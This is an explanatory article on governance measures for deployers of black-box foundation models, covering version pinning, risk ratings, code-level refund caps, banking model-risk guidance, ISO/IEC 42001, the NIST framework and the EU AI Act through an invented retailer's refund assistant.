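# Governance measures for reliable systems built on black-box foundation models

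## What engineers can and cannot know about a foundation model

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a company trains on broad data and that many organisations use as the base for different products. Most foundation models in commercial use are large language models, which take in text and produce text. The provider is the organisation that trains a model or serves it to others. The deployer is the organisation that builds a product on the model and puts that product into use. The model is usually a black box to the deployer, which means that engineers can judge it only by its inputs and outputs because they cannot see or do not understand its workings.

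Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Older methods of improving it rely on knowledge of a system's parts, gained from drawings, specifications or readable source code. Deployers of foundation models have little of that knowledge, which makes it hard to promise that a product will work, so they depend more heavily on governance measures. These are the standing rules, procedures and technical controls by which an organisation decides what a system may do, checks what it does and corrects it. Examples include naming the person who can switch an assistant off and adding code that refuses any refund above a set amount.

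### From a request to an answer

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and the deployer's software sends it requests and receives text through a network interface (an API). With an open-weight model, the deployer can download the trained parameters and run them itself. Both kinds of model process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling routine picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the routine always picks the most probable token.

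Much of the finished product lies outside the model. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Production-ready Trustworthy Foundation Model powered Software (FMware)* (Vasilevski, Rombaut and colleagues, 2025) describes the components developers usually add. They steer the model with written instructions, most importantly the system prompt, which is sent with every request. They supply documents retrieved by a search so that the model can base its answer on current facts. They also connect tools, which are other software the model can call, and add filters (often called guardrails) that check inputs or outputs and can block them.

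An invented retailer has a website assistant that runs on a hosted model, handles 50,000 customer conversations a month and can issue refunds. All figures for this retailer are illustrative assumptions. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the retailer's software combines the system prompt, the customer's message, the relevant passages of the returns policy and the order record into one long text and sends it to the model. The model may return a reply to the customer or a short structured request to call the refund tool with an order number and an amount. If the model requests a refund, ordinary code in the retailer's own program carries it out. Because the model only produces text, the retailer can check the request before that code moves any money.

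*Rethinking Software Engineering in the Foundation Model Era* (Hassan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) ranks such systems by how much the programmers leave open. The ranking runs from a single call to a model inside a fixed workflow to an autonomous agent that decides both the steps and their order. The retailer's assistant falls somewhere between. Its programmers fixed the set of tools, and the model chooses among them during the conversation. This makes it an agent, which is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools.

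The retailer's engineers can read the system prompt, the policy pages and the refund code, keep old versions of all three, and log the exact text the model receives and returns. But when the assistant makes a mistake, they often cannot tell which part was at fault. In *From Cool Demos to Production-Ready FMware*, Rajbahadur, Oliva and colleagues (2024) drew on meeting notes, conference reports and their own industrial projects, and found that developers struggle to tell a badly written prompt from a shortcoming of the model. If the assistant refunds a kettle that the policy excludes, the cause could be an ambiguous sentence in the prompt, an outdated policy page, or something inside the model that no log records.

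### Three sources of opacity

People call a model a black box for three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

An engineer who downloads an open-weight model has every parameter and can repeat every arithmetic step, but still cannot explain in useful terms why the model produced a particular output, such as a decision to issue a refund. Vasilevski and colleagues list this limited interpretability among the reasons that even a reliable prototype is hard to build. Research into a model's internal activity can provide warnings, but it is far from providing a full explanation.

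A commercial provider may also withhold details that it could technically disclose, including the model's parameters, training data, server setup and latest changes. A contract or a switch to an open-weight model can fill some of these gaps, though published parameters do not always come with a description of the training data.

The hardest to cure, I would argue if this were a matter of taste, is the missing specification.

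Someone can write down the correct output of a payroll routine for every input, but nobody could do this for the task "help the customer and apply the returns policy", because customers can type anything. A reliability figure for such a task has no fixed meaning until the deployer decides what counts as a failure.

Each kind of governance measure answers some of these reasons better than others.

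| Kind of measure | Reason it mainly answers | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of provider, contract terms, fixed model versions | Withheld details | Obtains some of the details, or holds them still |
| Reliability targets and test sets | Missing specification | States by example what a good output is |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Unexplained computation | Caps the harm from an output nobody predicted |
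| Checks at run time and human review | Unexplained computation, missing specification | Judges outputs one by one, since nobody can vouch for them beforehand |
| Re-testing after a change | Withheld details | Reveals effects that the provider did not describe |
| Monitoring and incident review | Missing specification | Turns up inputs that nobody thought to test |
| Assigned responsibility | None of the three | Settles who answers for the result anyway |

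An open-weight model would therefore help the retailer less than its engineers might hope. They could freeze it, which is very useful, but they would still have no explanation of how it computes its outputs and no specification of its task. Even a complete theory of the model's internals would not settle whether a goodwill refund on day 31 of a 30-day return window is correct.

### Identical requests, different answers

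A foundation model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where the sampling routine involves no randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause.

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In one experiment, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all very close to the correct answer of zero.

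Rounding alone does not explain why the order varies from one request to the next. He shows that the usual explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong for language models. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave bit-for-bit identical results, and the computation that produces an answer normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

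The output for the same prompt can vary with other users' traffic. A server processes requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When a batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the low-level GPU programs, called kernels, split a single sum across several cores and combine the parts at the end. That changes the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the result. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, the difference can reverse their ranking, and every later token is then based on different text. The server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, but no individual customer can arrange that.

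Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the company substituted kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable software was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, which the company had not put much effort into optimising.

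This test used one prompt and one model, and a short output such as a refund decision may vary less than an essay that has 1,000 tokens in which to diverge. Still, if a wrong refund were as rare as those 8 runs in 1,000, a single test run would miss it 99.2% of the time, and ten independent runs would miss it about 92% of the time. The retailer cannot replace the kernels on a provider's servers, so it has to repeat its tests and estimate how often each outcome occurs.

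Making answers repeatable would not make them reliable. A deterministic assistant could refuse the same valid refund request every time. Vasilevski and colleagues report that small changes in wording can drastically alter outputs, so the assistant could also treat two customers differently because they phrased the same complaint differently.

### Software of unknown provenance

Engineers were building critical products around components they could not inspect long before language models. The international standard IEC 62304 sets formal rules for using such components in medical devices. The American text of the standard (AAMI, 2016) defines "software of unknown provenance" as software that already exists, is generally available and was not developed for the medical device, or as previously developed software that lacks adequate records of its development. Common examples are operating systems,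 databases and code libraries.

*On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (Granlund, Mikkonen and Stirbu, 2021) sets out, clause by clause, the duties of a manufacturer that uses such a component. The manufacturer must specify what the component has to do and how well, and work out which dangerous situations could follow if it fails. It must also study the published list of known faults, assess how each change affects safety, and record exactly which components and versions the product contains. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021), by the same three researchers and a colleague, argues for applying these duties to third-party machine-learning models, whether the model arrives as a library, as data or as a service over a network. It is a position paper and does not test the idea.

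The retailer can do much of this too, although no medical rule requires it to. It can write down what it needs from the model, list what could go wrong and keep an inventory. A list of faults is harder to compile, because a fault is a departure from a specification. But AAMI's wording also allows an "anomaly" to be a departure from someone's perceptions or experience. Under that wording, a customer's complaint counts, so the retailer can compile its own list.

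Other habits depend on a component staying the same. FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), guidance from the US medical regulator, recommends that a device ideally check at start-up that all its software is the correct version, and warn the operator and shut down safely if it isn't. It also recommends validating the device with each version of the component that the maker allows, and testing the whole system again after a change. The retailer's software can check the model name that a provider reports, but it can't confirm that the model behind the name is the one the retailer tested, so it would miss an unannounced update. Granlund and colleagues saw the same difficulty in ordinary cloud services, whose customers struggle to ensure that components remain unchanged after validation. Engineers can still re-test a system built on a foundation model, but they need to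 run each test repeatedly because the system may pass once and fail the next time.

Standards bodies have yet to close this gap. In June, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) issued guidance on the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but it excluded devices that use large language models or generative AI. A draft second edition of IEC 62304, posted by the British standards body BSI, keeps the duties for unknown components but excludes the validation of an AI system's emergent behaviour from its scope. The Johner Institute, which follows the revision, reported in July 2026 that the new edition might not be published until 2029.

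The most transferable habit may be to assume failure. Medical device manufacturers decide how strictly to treat a piece of software by assuming that it will fail and asking what injury could follow. They use this assumption only to set the software's risk class, not to estimate how often it fails. Kaestner, in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, explains that effective safeguards outside the software can lower its risk class, but safeguards inside it cannot. Applied loosely to the retailer, this reasoning means that a system prompt instruction never to refund more than the purchase price deserves little credit, because it works only if the model follows it, whereas a cap in the refund code holds whatever the model does.

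Software engineers call that sort of cap a protective wrapper, a layer of code around a component whose internals the designers cannot change. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2001), in *On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items*, treated wrappers as redundant software that detects errors or suspicious activity and recovers where possible. Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky, in *Wrapping the Future*, reported encouraging results from an experiment with an off-the-shelf component central to a steam boiler's control system, and Randell (2004) described the wrapper as very effective in reducing serious failures. His assessment was preliminary and based on a single simulated boiler, so it supports the principle more than any particular success rate.

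The method also suits a boiler, since its controller deals in physical quantities with known safe ranges. The retailer's refund tool is similar because code can compare the refund with the price paid and reject anything higher. Code can't make the same kind of comparison for a paragraph that explains the returns policy to a customer. A filter on that paragraph has to interpret the words, and it can also be wrong.

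## Assigning responsibility and matching controls to risk

Someone at the retailer has to decide that the refund code needs a cap and set the amount. A governance programme is a routine for making such decisions. The organisation lists every use of a model, names an owner for each, and rates each by how much harm an error could do and how much the system does on its own. The rating determines the controls, and someone outside the project can refuse release. A team can do all of this without knowing how the model works internally, because the steps concern consequences and permissions.

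### The inventory and the owner

An inventory should list uses rather than models, because the same model can pose different risks in different uses. The retailer might start with its assistant and then find that marketing staff draft emails with the same hosted model, and that a supplier's recruitment software uses another one to sort job applications. Providers' bills and lists of API keys can help it find unreported uses. These records don't show models built into purchased software, so purchasing staff have to ask suppliers about them.

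Even the people who run an AI system can be wrong about how many models it contains. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about AI systems in active use, and some realised only midway through the interview that their system contained several models. One of these systems films people over 65 doing exercises and gives them a report on their physical risk. A physiotherapist checks the animated skeleton produced by the first model, but nobody checks the report, which a second model writes. An inventory entry reading "reviewed by a physiotherapist" would have been true of the skeleton but badly misleading about the report.

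A useful entry therefore records the limits of a use as well as its name. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The retailer would probably benefit most from recording what the assistant is not for, because customers can type anything into it.

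The owner should be a person. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, offers a good test of whether a bank can name the individual accountable for each running agent, "not the committee, not the function", without first making a phone call. Many organisations have not even settled which department that individual should come from. Jorgensen and colleagues found that either the chief technology officer or the chief risk officer mainly held control, with no standard arrangement, and that this often left governance misaligned.

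The owner named in the inventory also needs the authority to stop harm, rather than only take the blame afterwards. If the assistant starts paying invalid claims on a Saturday night, the assistant's owner at the retailer must be able to switch off refunds without first getting a director's approval.

### Rating the same assistant twice

An organization can use a rating scheme to make decisions based on its inventory. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scheme that combines autonomy and impact. The autonomy scale has four levels: at "assisted" the model only improves a person's own work, at "guided" it makes suggestions that a person must approve, at "supervised" it carries out tasks while a person watches, and at "fully automated" nobody checks the output before use. The impact scale runs from low, where consequences are minimal or reversible,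 to high, where an error could seriously damage safety, reliability or compliance. Together, the scales give four levels of risk, from minimal to high.

The scheme was written for engineering departments, but it applies to the retailer with little adjustment. The assistant needs a separate rating for each of its two jobs.

| | Answering questions | Issuing refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible error | Tells a customer that a cracked kettle is safe to use | Pays the same invalid claim again and again |
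| Autonomy | Fully automated | Fully automated |
| Impact | High, because some questions concern safety | Medium, because the loss is money |
| Risk before controls | High | Medium |
| Control that lowers the risk | A filter passes safety questions to staff | Code caps each refund and the daily total |
| Weakness of that control | The filter can misread a question | The cap still allows small invalid refunds |

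Answering customers' questions is riskier than issuing refunds because a few of the 50,000 monthly conversations involve safety. Refunds would be the greater risk if the assistant only discussed delivery times and opening hours, since wrong answers about those are easy to correct. Refunds are also easier to make safe because code can cap them. The retailer should be slow to lower the risk rating for answering questions just because a filter exists.

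Each risk level has its own controls. For minimal risk, Otten and colleagues consider ordinary quality management enough, with a person checking that outputs are plausible. They add continuous monitoring at low risk. At medium risk they want explicit validation before deployment and a person who confirms the results, and at high risk they want comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms and a person able to intervene at any time. They also recommend explainable AI from the low level upwards. A deployer can't really follow that recommendation with a hosted language model, and would do better to put the effort into testing and limiting the model's tools.

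The two scales leave out frequency, as Otten and colleagues acknowledge. Car safety standards consider exposure as well as severity and controllability, and Otten and colleagues treat exposure as how widely people use the model. Suppose the retailer's assistant issues 2,000 refunds a month, averaging £40, and 1% are wrong. A finance director might accept the resulting £800 loss. But if customers discover a phrase that always produces a refund, and the only control is a cap of £100 per refund, the same 2,000 refunds could cost £200,000. An ambiguous sentence in the system prompt can affect everyone who asks, whereas a clerk who misreads the policy affects only the customers that clerk serves. These figures are assumptions, but the gap between the average loss and the worst month is the reason to limit the daily total as well.

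Risk ratings should depend mainly on how a model is used, and little on how sophisticated it is. OCC (2026) suggests that banks may classify uses by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft. By the same logic, the retailer needs a new rating as soon as it connects the assistant to a tool for changing delivery addresses, even if the model stays the same.

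### Someone who can refuse

The people who built a product are poorly placed to decide whether it is ready. Banks have dealt with this problem for longer than most. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 (2011), their main guidance on the risks of statistical and financial models, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about changes, from development to monitoring. These experts need enough knowledge to find flaws, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to make somebody act.

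Standing is the easiest of these to neglect. A reviewer may write an excellent memo about the refund tool, and the launch may still go ahead as planned. The simplest remedy is a release gate, which keeps the assistant from going live until the reviewer signs. Only a named senior manager can overrule a refusal, and must do so in writing. One system that Jorgensen and colleagues documented, a mental health triage tool, has several such gates. A group of people with lived experience must approve it before deployment, and the project board, a clinical and operational design authority, and a technical designer must also sign off.

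The retailer does not need a new department to validate the assistant. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. An engineer from the warehouse software team could do the review, given time and access to the test results, provided nobody judges that engineer by whether the assistant launches before Christmas.

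Some deadlines will still fall before validation is complete. The guidance allows a bank to use a model before then if there is an urgent business need, but recommends that the bank tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For the retailer, this could mean launching at Christmas with refunds capped at £20 and having a person read every refund conversation the next morning. The exception should have an expiry date, because a busy team is otherwise likely to leave it in place.

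### Validating a model that someone else built

The principles in SR 26-2 also apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method. The bank or an outside party should validate the product. Good practice includes understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance; monitoring it in use; and documenting and justifying any customisation.

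A deployer of a hosted foundation model can do only part of this because much about the model is withheld or unexplained. The guidance acknowledges that comparing a model with others may be more practical than studying its theory. The retailer could run the same refund cases through two providers' models and examine the cases where the outputs differ. It can also fully document its own customisation.

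The retailer then has to rely mostly on what the guidance calls outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. This works well for a credit model, which predicts whether a borrower will repay, because the lender eventually finds out. But no later event shows whether the assistant explained the returns policy correctly, so the retailer has to have someone check a sample of conversations against the policy, and that person's judgement becomes part of the measurement.

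All this comes from guidance that excludes systems like the retailer's. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under SR 26-2, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for anything the document does not cover. So a bank must still govern its chatbot, but has to work out for itself how. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Failure to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

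The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April notice that accompanied the guidance, said a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would come "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

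Examiners are already looking at banks' use of AI, although the guidance is unfinished. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC's framework, published in November, sets no expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster point out, but it shows them what an examiner may ask. It also treats some of the older principles as instructive for generative AI, with adjustments for models that give varying answers or that a third party keeps updating. Separate guidance on suppliers is still only proposed, and agencies extended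 its comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act

Outside banking, deployers usually turn to one of two general frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, much as ISO 9001 is for managing quality. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard's requirements. A deployer has to define which activities its AI management system covers, have senior management adopt a policy and assign roles, and assess the risks and the effects on people. It then selects controls and justifies in writing any that it omits from the standard's list. It must also carry out internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals.

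The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It groups desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Several of these outcomes match the steps above: the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, includes people who did not build the system in its assessments, decides whether to deploy the system, and makes someone responsible for switching it off if it misbehaves.

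In practice, the two frameworks differ mostly in what a deployer must be able to prove. ISO/IEC 42001 requires documents and records that an auditor can inspect, while under the NIST framework the organisation decides how far to go and what to write down. A retailer with one assistant could use the NIST framework as a checklist in one afternoon meeting, and consider ISO certification if its business customers begin to ask for it. Neither framework sets a maximum error rate, so an assistant that got one refund in fifty wrong could satisfy both if the retailer had assessed and accepted that rate.

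The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, whose failure could significantly harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer of such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

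A customer service assistant is not normally high-risk under the Act, but the recruitment software in the retailer's inventory probably is. This is a good reason to make the inventory before reading the law. "Provider" also has a broader meaning in the Act than engineers tend to give it. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name can count as the system's provider, which brings more demanding duties.

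### Governance in twenty deployed systems

Jorgensen and colleagues built Fabric, a public repository, to record what organisations using AI actually do, as opposed to what frameworks recommend. Over five months the researchers sent more than 80 invitations and collected 20 uses of AI, including credit lending, chest X-rays and a local government chatbot. In each interview, which lasted about 45 minutes, the interviewers and the practitioner drew a diagram of the system together, marking where a person or a rule could change the result. The researchers defined AI broadly, including simple rule-based systems as well as language models.

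Most of the practitioners could name the regulations and industry standards of their own field, such as data protection law or the rules for medical devices, but could not point to any guidelines on good AI governance. The researchers suggest that such governance may not exist, or that it may not reach the people who run the systems. The effect on the customer is much the same in either case, since engineers who have never seen a policy will not change the code to follow it.

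Many of the organisations had bought their AI systems from third parties, which gave them less control over the internals. The researchers worried that poor visibility between organisations would make failures hard to trace and correct. One organisation with a bought-in writing assistant had chosen the least restrictive setting of the supplier's sensitivity filter. The researchers class this as an ad-hoc practice, their term for a measure that a developer or user decides subjectively, without an organisational rule. The setting may well have been right, but a choice like this can determine much of a product's behaviour, so a working programme would record it in the inventory with the reason for it and the name of the person responsible.

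The retailer's assistant most resembles four of the systems, including a call centre's virtual assistant, that handle some cases alone and pass others to a person. Jorgensen and colleagues write at one point that all of these except an insurance system relied on ad-hoc practice. Elsewhere they list only two uses in the whole repository with nothing stricter than ad-hoc practice, and one of those is the writing assistant, which is not among the four. It is therefore unclear exactly how many of the four relied on ad-hoc practice alone. Systems with the least human supervision did not have the weakest governance, since all four systems whose final output no person could change came under regulation.

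Fabric's researchers recruited practitioners largely through their own networks and could not verify what the practitioners told them. Their early interviews also covered organisational rules less than the later ones did. Fabric is good evidence that particular gaps exist, but it can't establish how common they are.

### Whether programmes reduce failures

There is little direct evidence that a governance programme makes AI products fail less often. Jorgensen and colleagues call the practical efficacy of guidelines such as NIST's unclear, and say they cannot conclude anything about effectiveness from their repository alone. Evidence is also limited for the companies that develop the most capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister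 Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks immature, with "significant evidence gaps".

Comparing certified and uncertified companies would be fairly easy, but the results would be very hard to interpret. Companies that pay for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may have been careful already, which would make certification look more effective than it is. A comparison of legally regulated and unregulated systems could have the opposite bias. If legislators regulate the most dangerous systems most strictly, regulated systems may have more serious failures even when the rules help.

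Surveys can show how many companies have an inventory or a named owner, but not whether the inventory is complete or the owner has ever stopped a release. Respondents also have a motive to describe their employers favorably. Jorgensen and colleagues raise the same concern about their interviews.

A before-and-after comparison is more informative, but a single company will struggle to interpret the result. Suppose the retailer finds 60 wrong refunds in the month before it starts a programme and 45 in a month afterwards. If errors occur independently, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Better detection can also hide an improvement. If the true number of wrong refunds falls from 120 to 80 while the share that staff notice rises from half to three quarters, the retailer records 60 in both months. The provider may also have updated the model between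 the two months. A large company with dozens of assistants could get a clearer result by introducing the programme to them in random order and auditing the same number of conversations from each throughout.

Until somebody does that, the case for formal programmes rests mainly on how they work. A careful inventory finds things like the unchecked second model in the exercise system, and a rating exercise makes it more likely that somebody asks for a refund cap before launch. These are good reasons, but they support particular steps more strongly than a whole programme.

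Sceptics argue that organisations end up producing documents for their own sake. A certificate shows that a process exists, and a team can complete every form without changing any code. In banking, the OCC clarified in 2025 that its guidance on model risk did not require small community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some people had read flexible advice as a fixed annual duty. The OCC's new framework has sixteen components, and a small retailer that tried to write a policy for each could easily spend its whole budget before testing how its system handles refunds.

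Once or twice a year, the retailer's owner could submit a release with a deliberate fault, such as a refund cap with an extra zero, to see whether the reviewer refuses it. This check takes little effort, and both sides could agree to it. The fault should stay in a test copy of the system, and a second person should know about it in case the reviewer approves the release.

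## Choosing a model and a provider

Before committing to a model, a deployer can read the provider's documents, look up third-party tests and try the model on its own cases. These show how the model behaves today. After launch, the deployer depends on its contract, which can specify how long a version stays available, how much notice the provider must give of changes and what the provider may do with the data.

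### Matching a system card to a model

A system card is a provider's own report on a model's abilities, weaknesses and safety tests. Some are very long, such as the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which has more than 200 pages. The retailer can skip most of the material on weapons and look for results on whether the model invents facts, whether users can manipulate it and how it uses tools.

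The retailer then has to check that the results belong to the version it would buy. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that this is often impossible. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request versions by dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't link the two sets of names. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 is clearer because it reports tests of the final released version, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Those figures are a sensible way to look for the worst case, but they don't describe the model the retailer's customers would use.

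### Snapshots and aliases

Providers sell access to models under two kinds of name. A snapshot identifier refers to one fixed version of a model, called a snapshot. An alias refers to whichever snapshot the provider chooses, and the provider can point it at a newer one.

The model behind an alias can change many times. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes recorded ten releases under that name over nineteen months. With one of them, version 2.5, DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to the same new model and kept the old names so that customers' software would still work. A retailer that tested deepseek-chat in its first month could have run the same code a year later with a different model answering its customers.

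DeepSeek published these changes, so they were not silent updates. A silent update is a change in a served model's behaviour that the provider does not disclose and tie to a named version and date. But a retailer that never read the release notes would have been no better informed than if the updates had been silent.

Aliases suit a team that wants improvements without effort, such as marketing staff who draft emails. A snapshot is better for an assistant that pays refunds, because the test results then apply to the version in use. However, the provider may still change the filters, hidden instructions or server software around a snapshot, and will eventually retire it.

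### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's study, published in August 2026, measured how much providers disclose about such changes. Their scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups: version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement, the link between safety tests and versions, repeatability, and support for outside monitoring. They applied it to nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21). Four further questions covered seven hosts, companies that serve models, often ones trained by other organisations.

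Providers scored an average of 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. Meta scored lowest, with 8 out of 37, and OpenAI highest, with 23. Cohere scored 22, a slightly larger share of its maximum than OpenAI's, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The individual answers are more useful to a buyer than the totals.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
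| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents snapshots that a customer can pin | 5 |
| Has terms that leave outsiders free to benchmark | 3 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

All nine providers include versions in their model names, but only five document that a customer can stay on a fixed version. The last row is zero because customers must rely on the provider's assurance that the parameters, hidden instructions and filters behind a name match those in the safety report.

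The host Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that a provider could tie a test to a fixed version. The customer would still have to trust that Replicate runs the files whose hash it displays.

Changelogs are common (eight providers publish one), but they mostly cover launches and prices. Few describe how an existing model's behaviour has changed. The paper's text gives the number as four providers, but the code beside that sentence gives three.

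Six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly bans it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to build or support competing products, and the wording could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports said benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Providers are unlikely to enforce these terms against the retailer because it sells kettles, not models, but it should get written permission before comparing models.

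One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so the rate of agreement between raters is unknown. All the evidence was public, so a low score means that a provider publishes little. Its internal practices or private contracts with large customers may be better. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study, which made its practices harder to confirm. The ranking is less certain than the zero in the last row, because a single counterexample would have disproved the zero and the researchers searched for one.

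### One model, several hosts

The retailer may be able to buy the same model from its developer or from a cloud company, and the two services can differ. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. If the retailer tested through OpenAI and launched on Azure, the filters might block complaints about a carving knife, a problem the tests would have missed.

Hosts can also run the same parameters at different numerical precisions. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory and makes a model cheaper to serve, but it changes the arithmetic and so can change the answers. Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing it. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed this setting.

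Retirement dates for the same model also differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it until August 2026. A deployer unprepared for a retirement might therefore be able to keep using the model for a while by switching hosts.

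Abraham and Bucknall documented different settings and dates but did not measure how much the answers differed. The retailer can find out by running its trial through the host it intends to use, with the same filters switched on.

### What providers must disclose

European law gives some deployers a right to documentation. Article 53 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, covers "general-purpose AI models", which include most foundation models. A provider must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) that the documentation should give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

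*Annex XII*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists the minimum contents of the documentation. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, licence, and maximum input size, as well as how it works with outside hardware and software and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on the list. Article 53 mentions them only in the fuller documentation that regulators can request, so the retailer will probably have to ask for them separately.

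Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* reports that signatories to the Act's voluntary Code of Practice document each model version and keep the documentation for ten years, and that a company building on the model can in some circumstances get additional information within 14 days of asking. The code's standard form, reproduced in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, has entries for the names of all public versions and for evidence that a model is authentic. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the code by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the Act still binds them.

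Two gaps matter to deployers. First, providers of models under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply documentation unless the Act classes the models as posing systemic risk. Second, Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules do not clearly define terms such as "material" change, and the rules also focus on the model itself. A provider could therefore change the retailer's assistant by tightening a filter or sending some requests to a cheaper model, without clearly triggering any duty.

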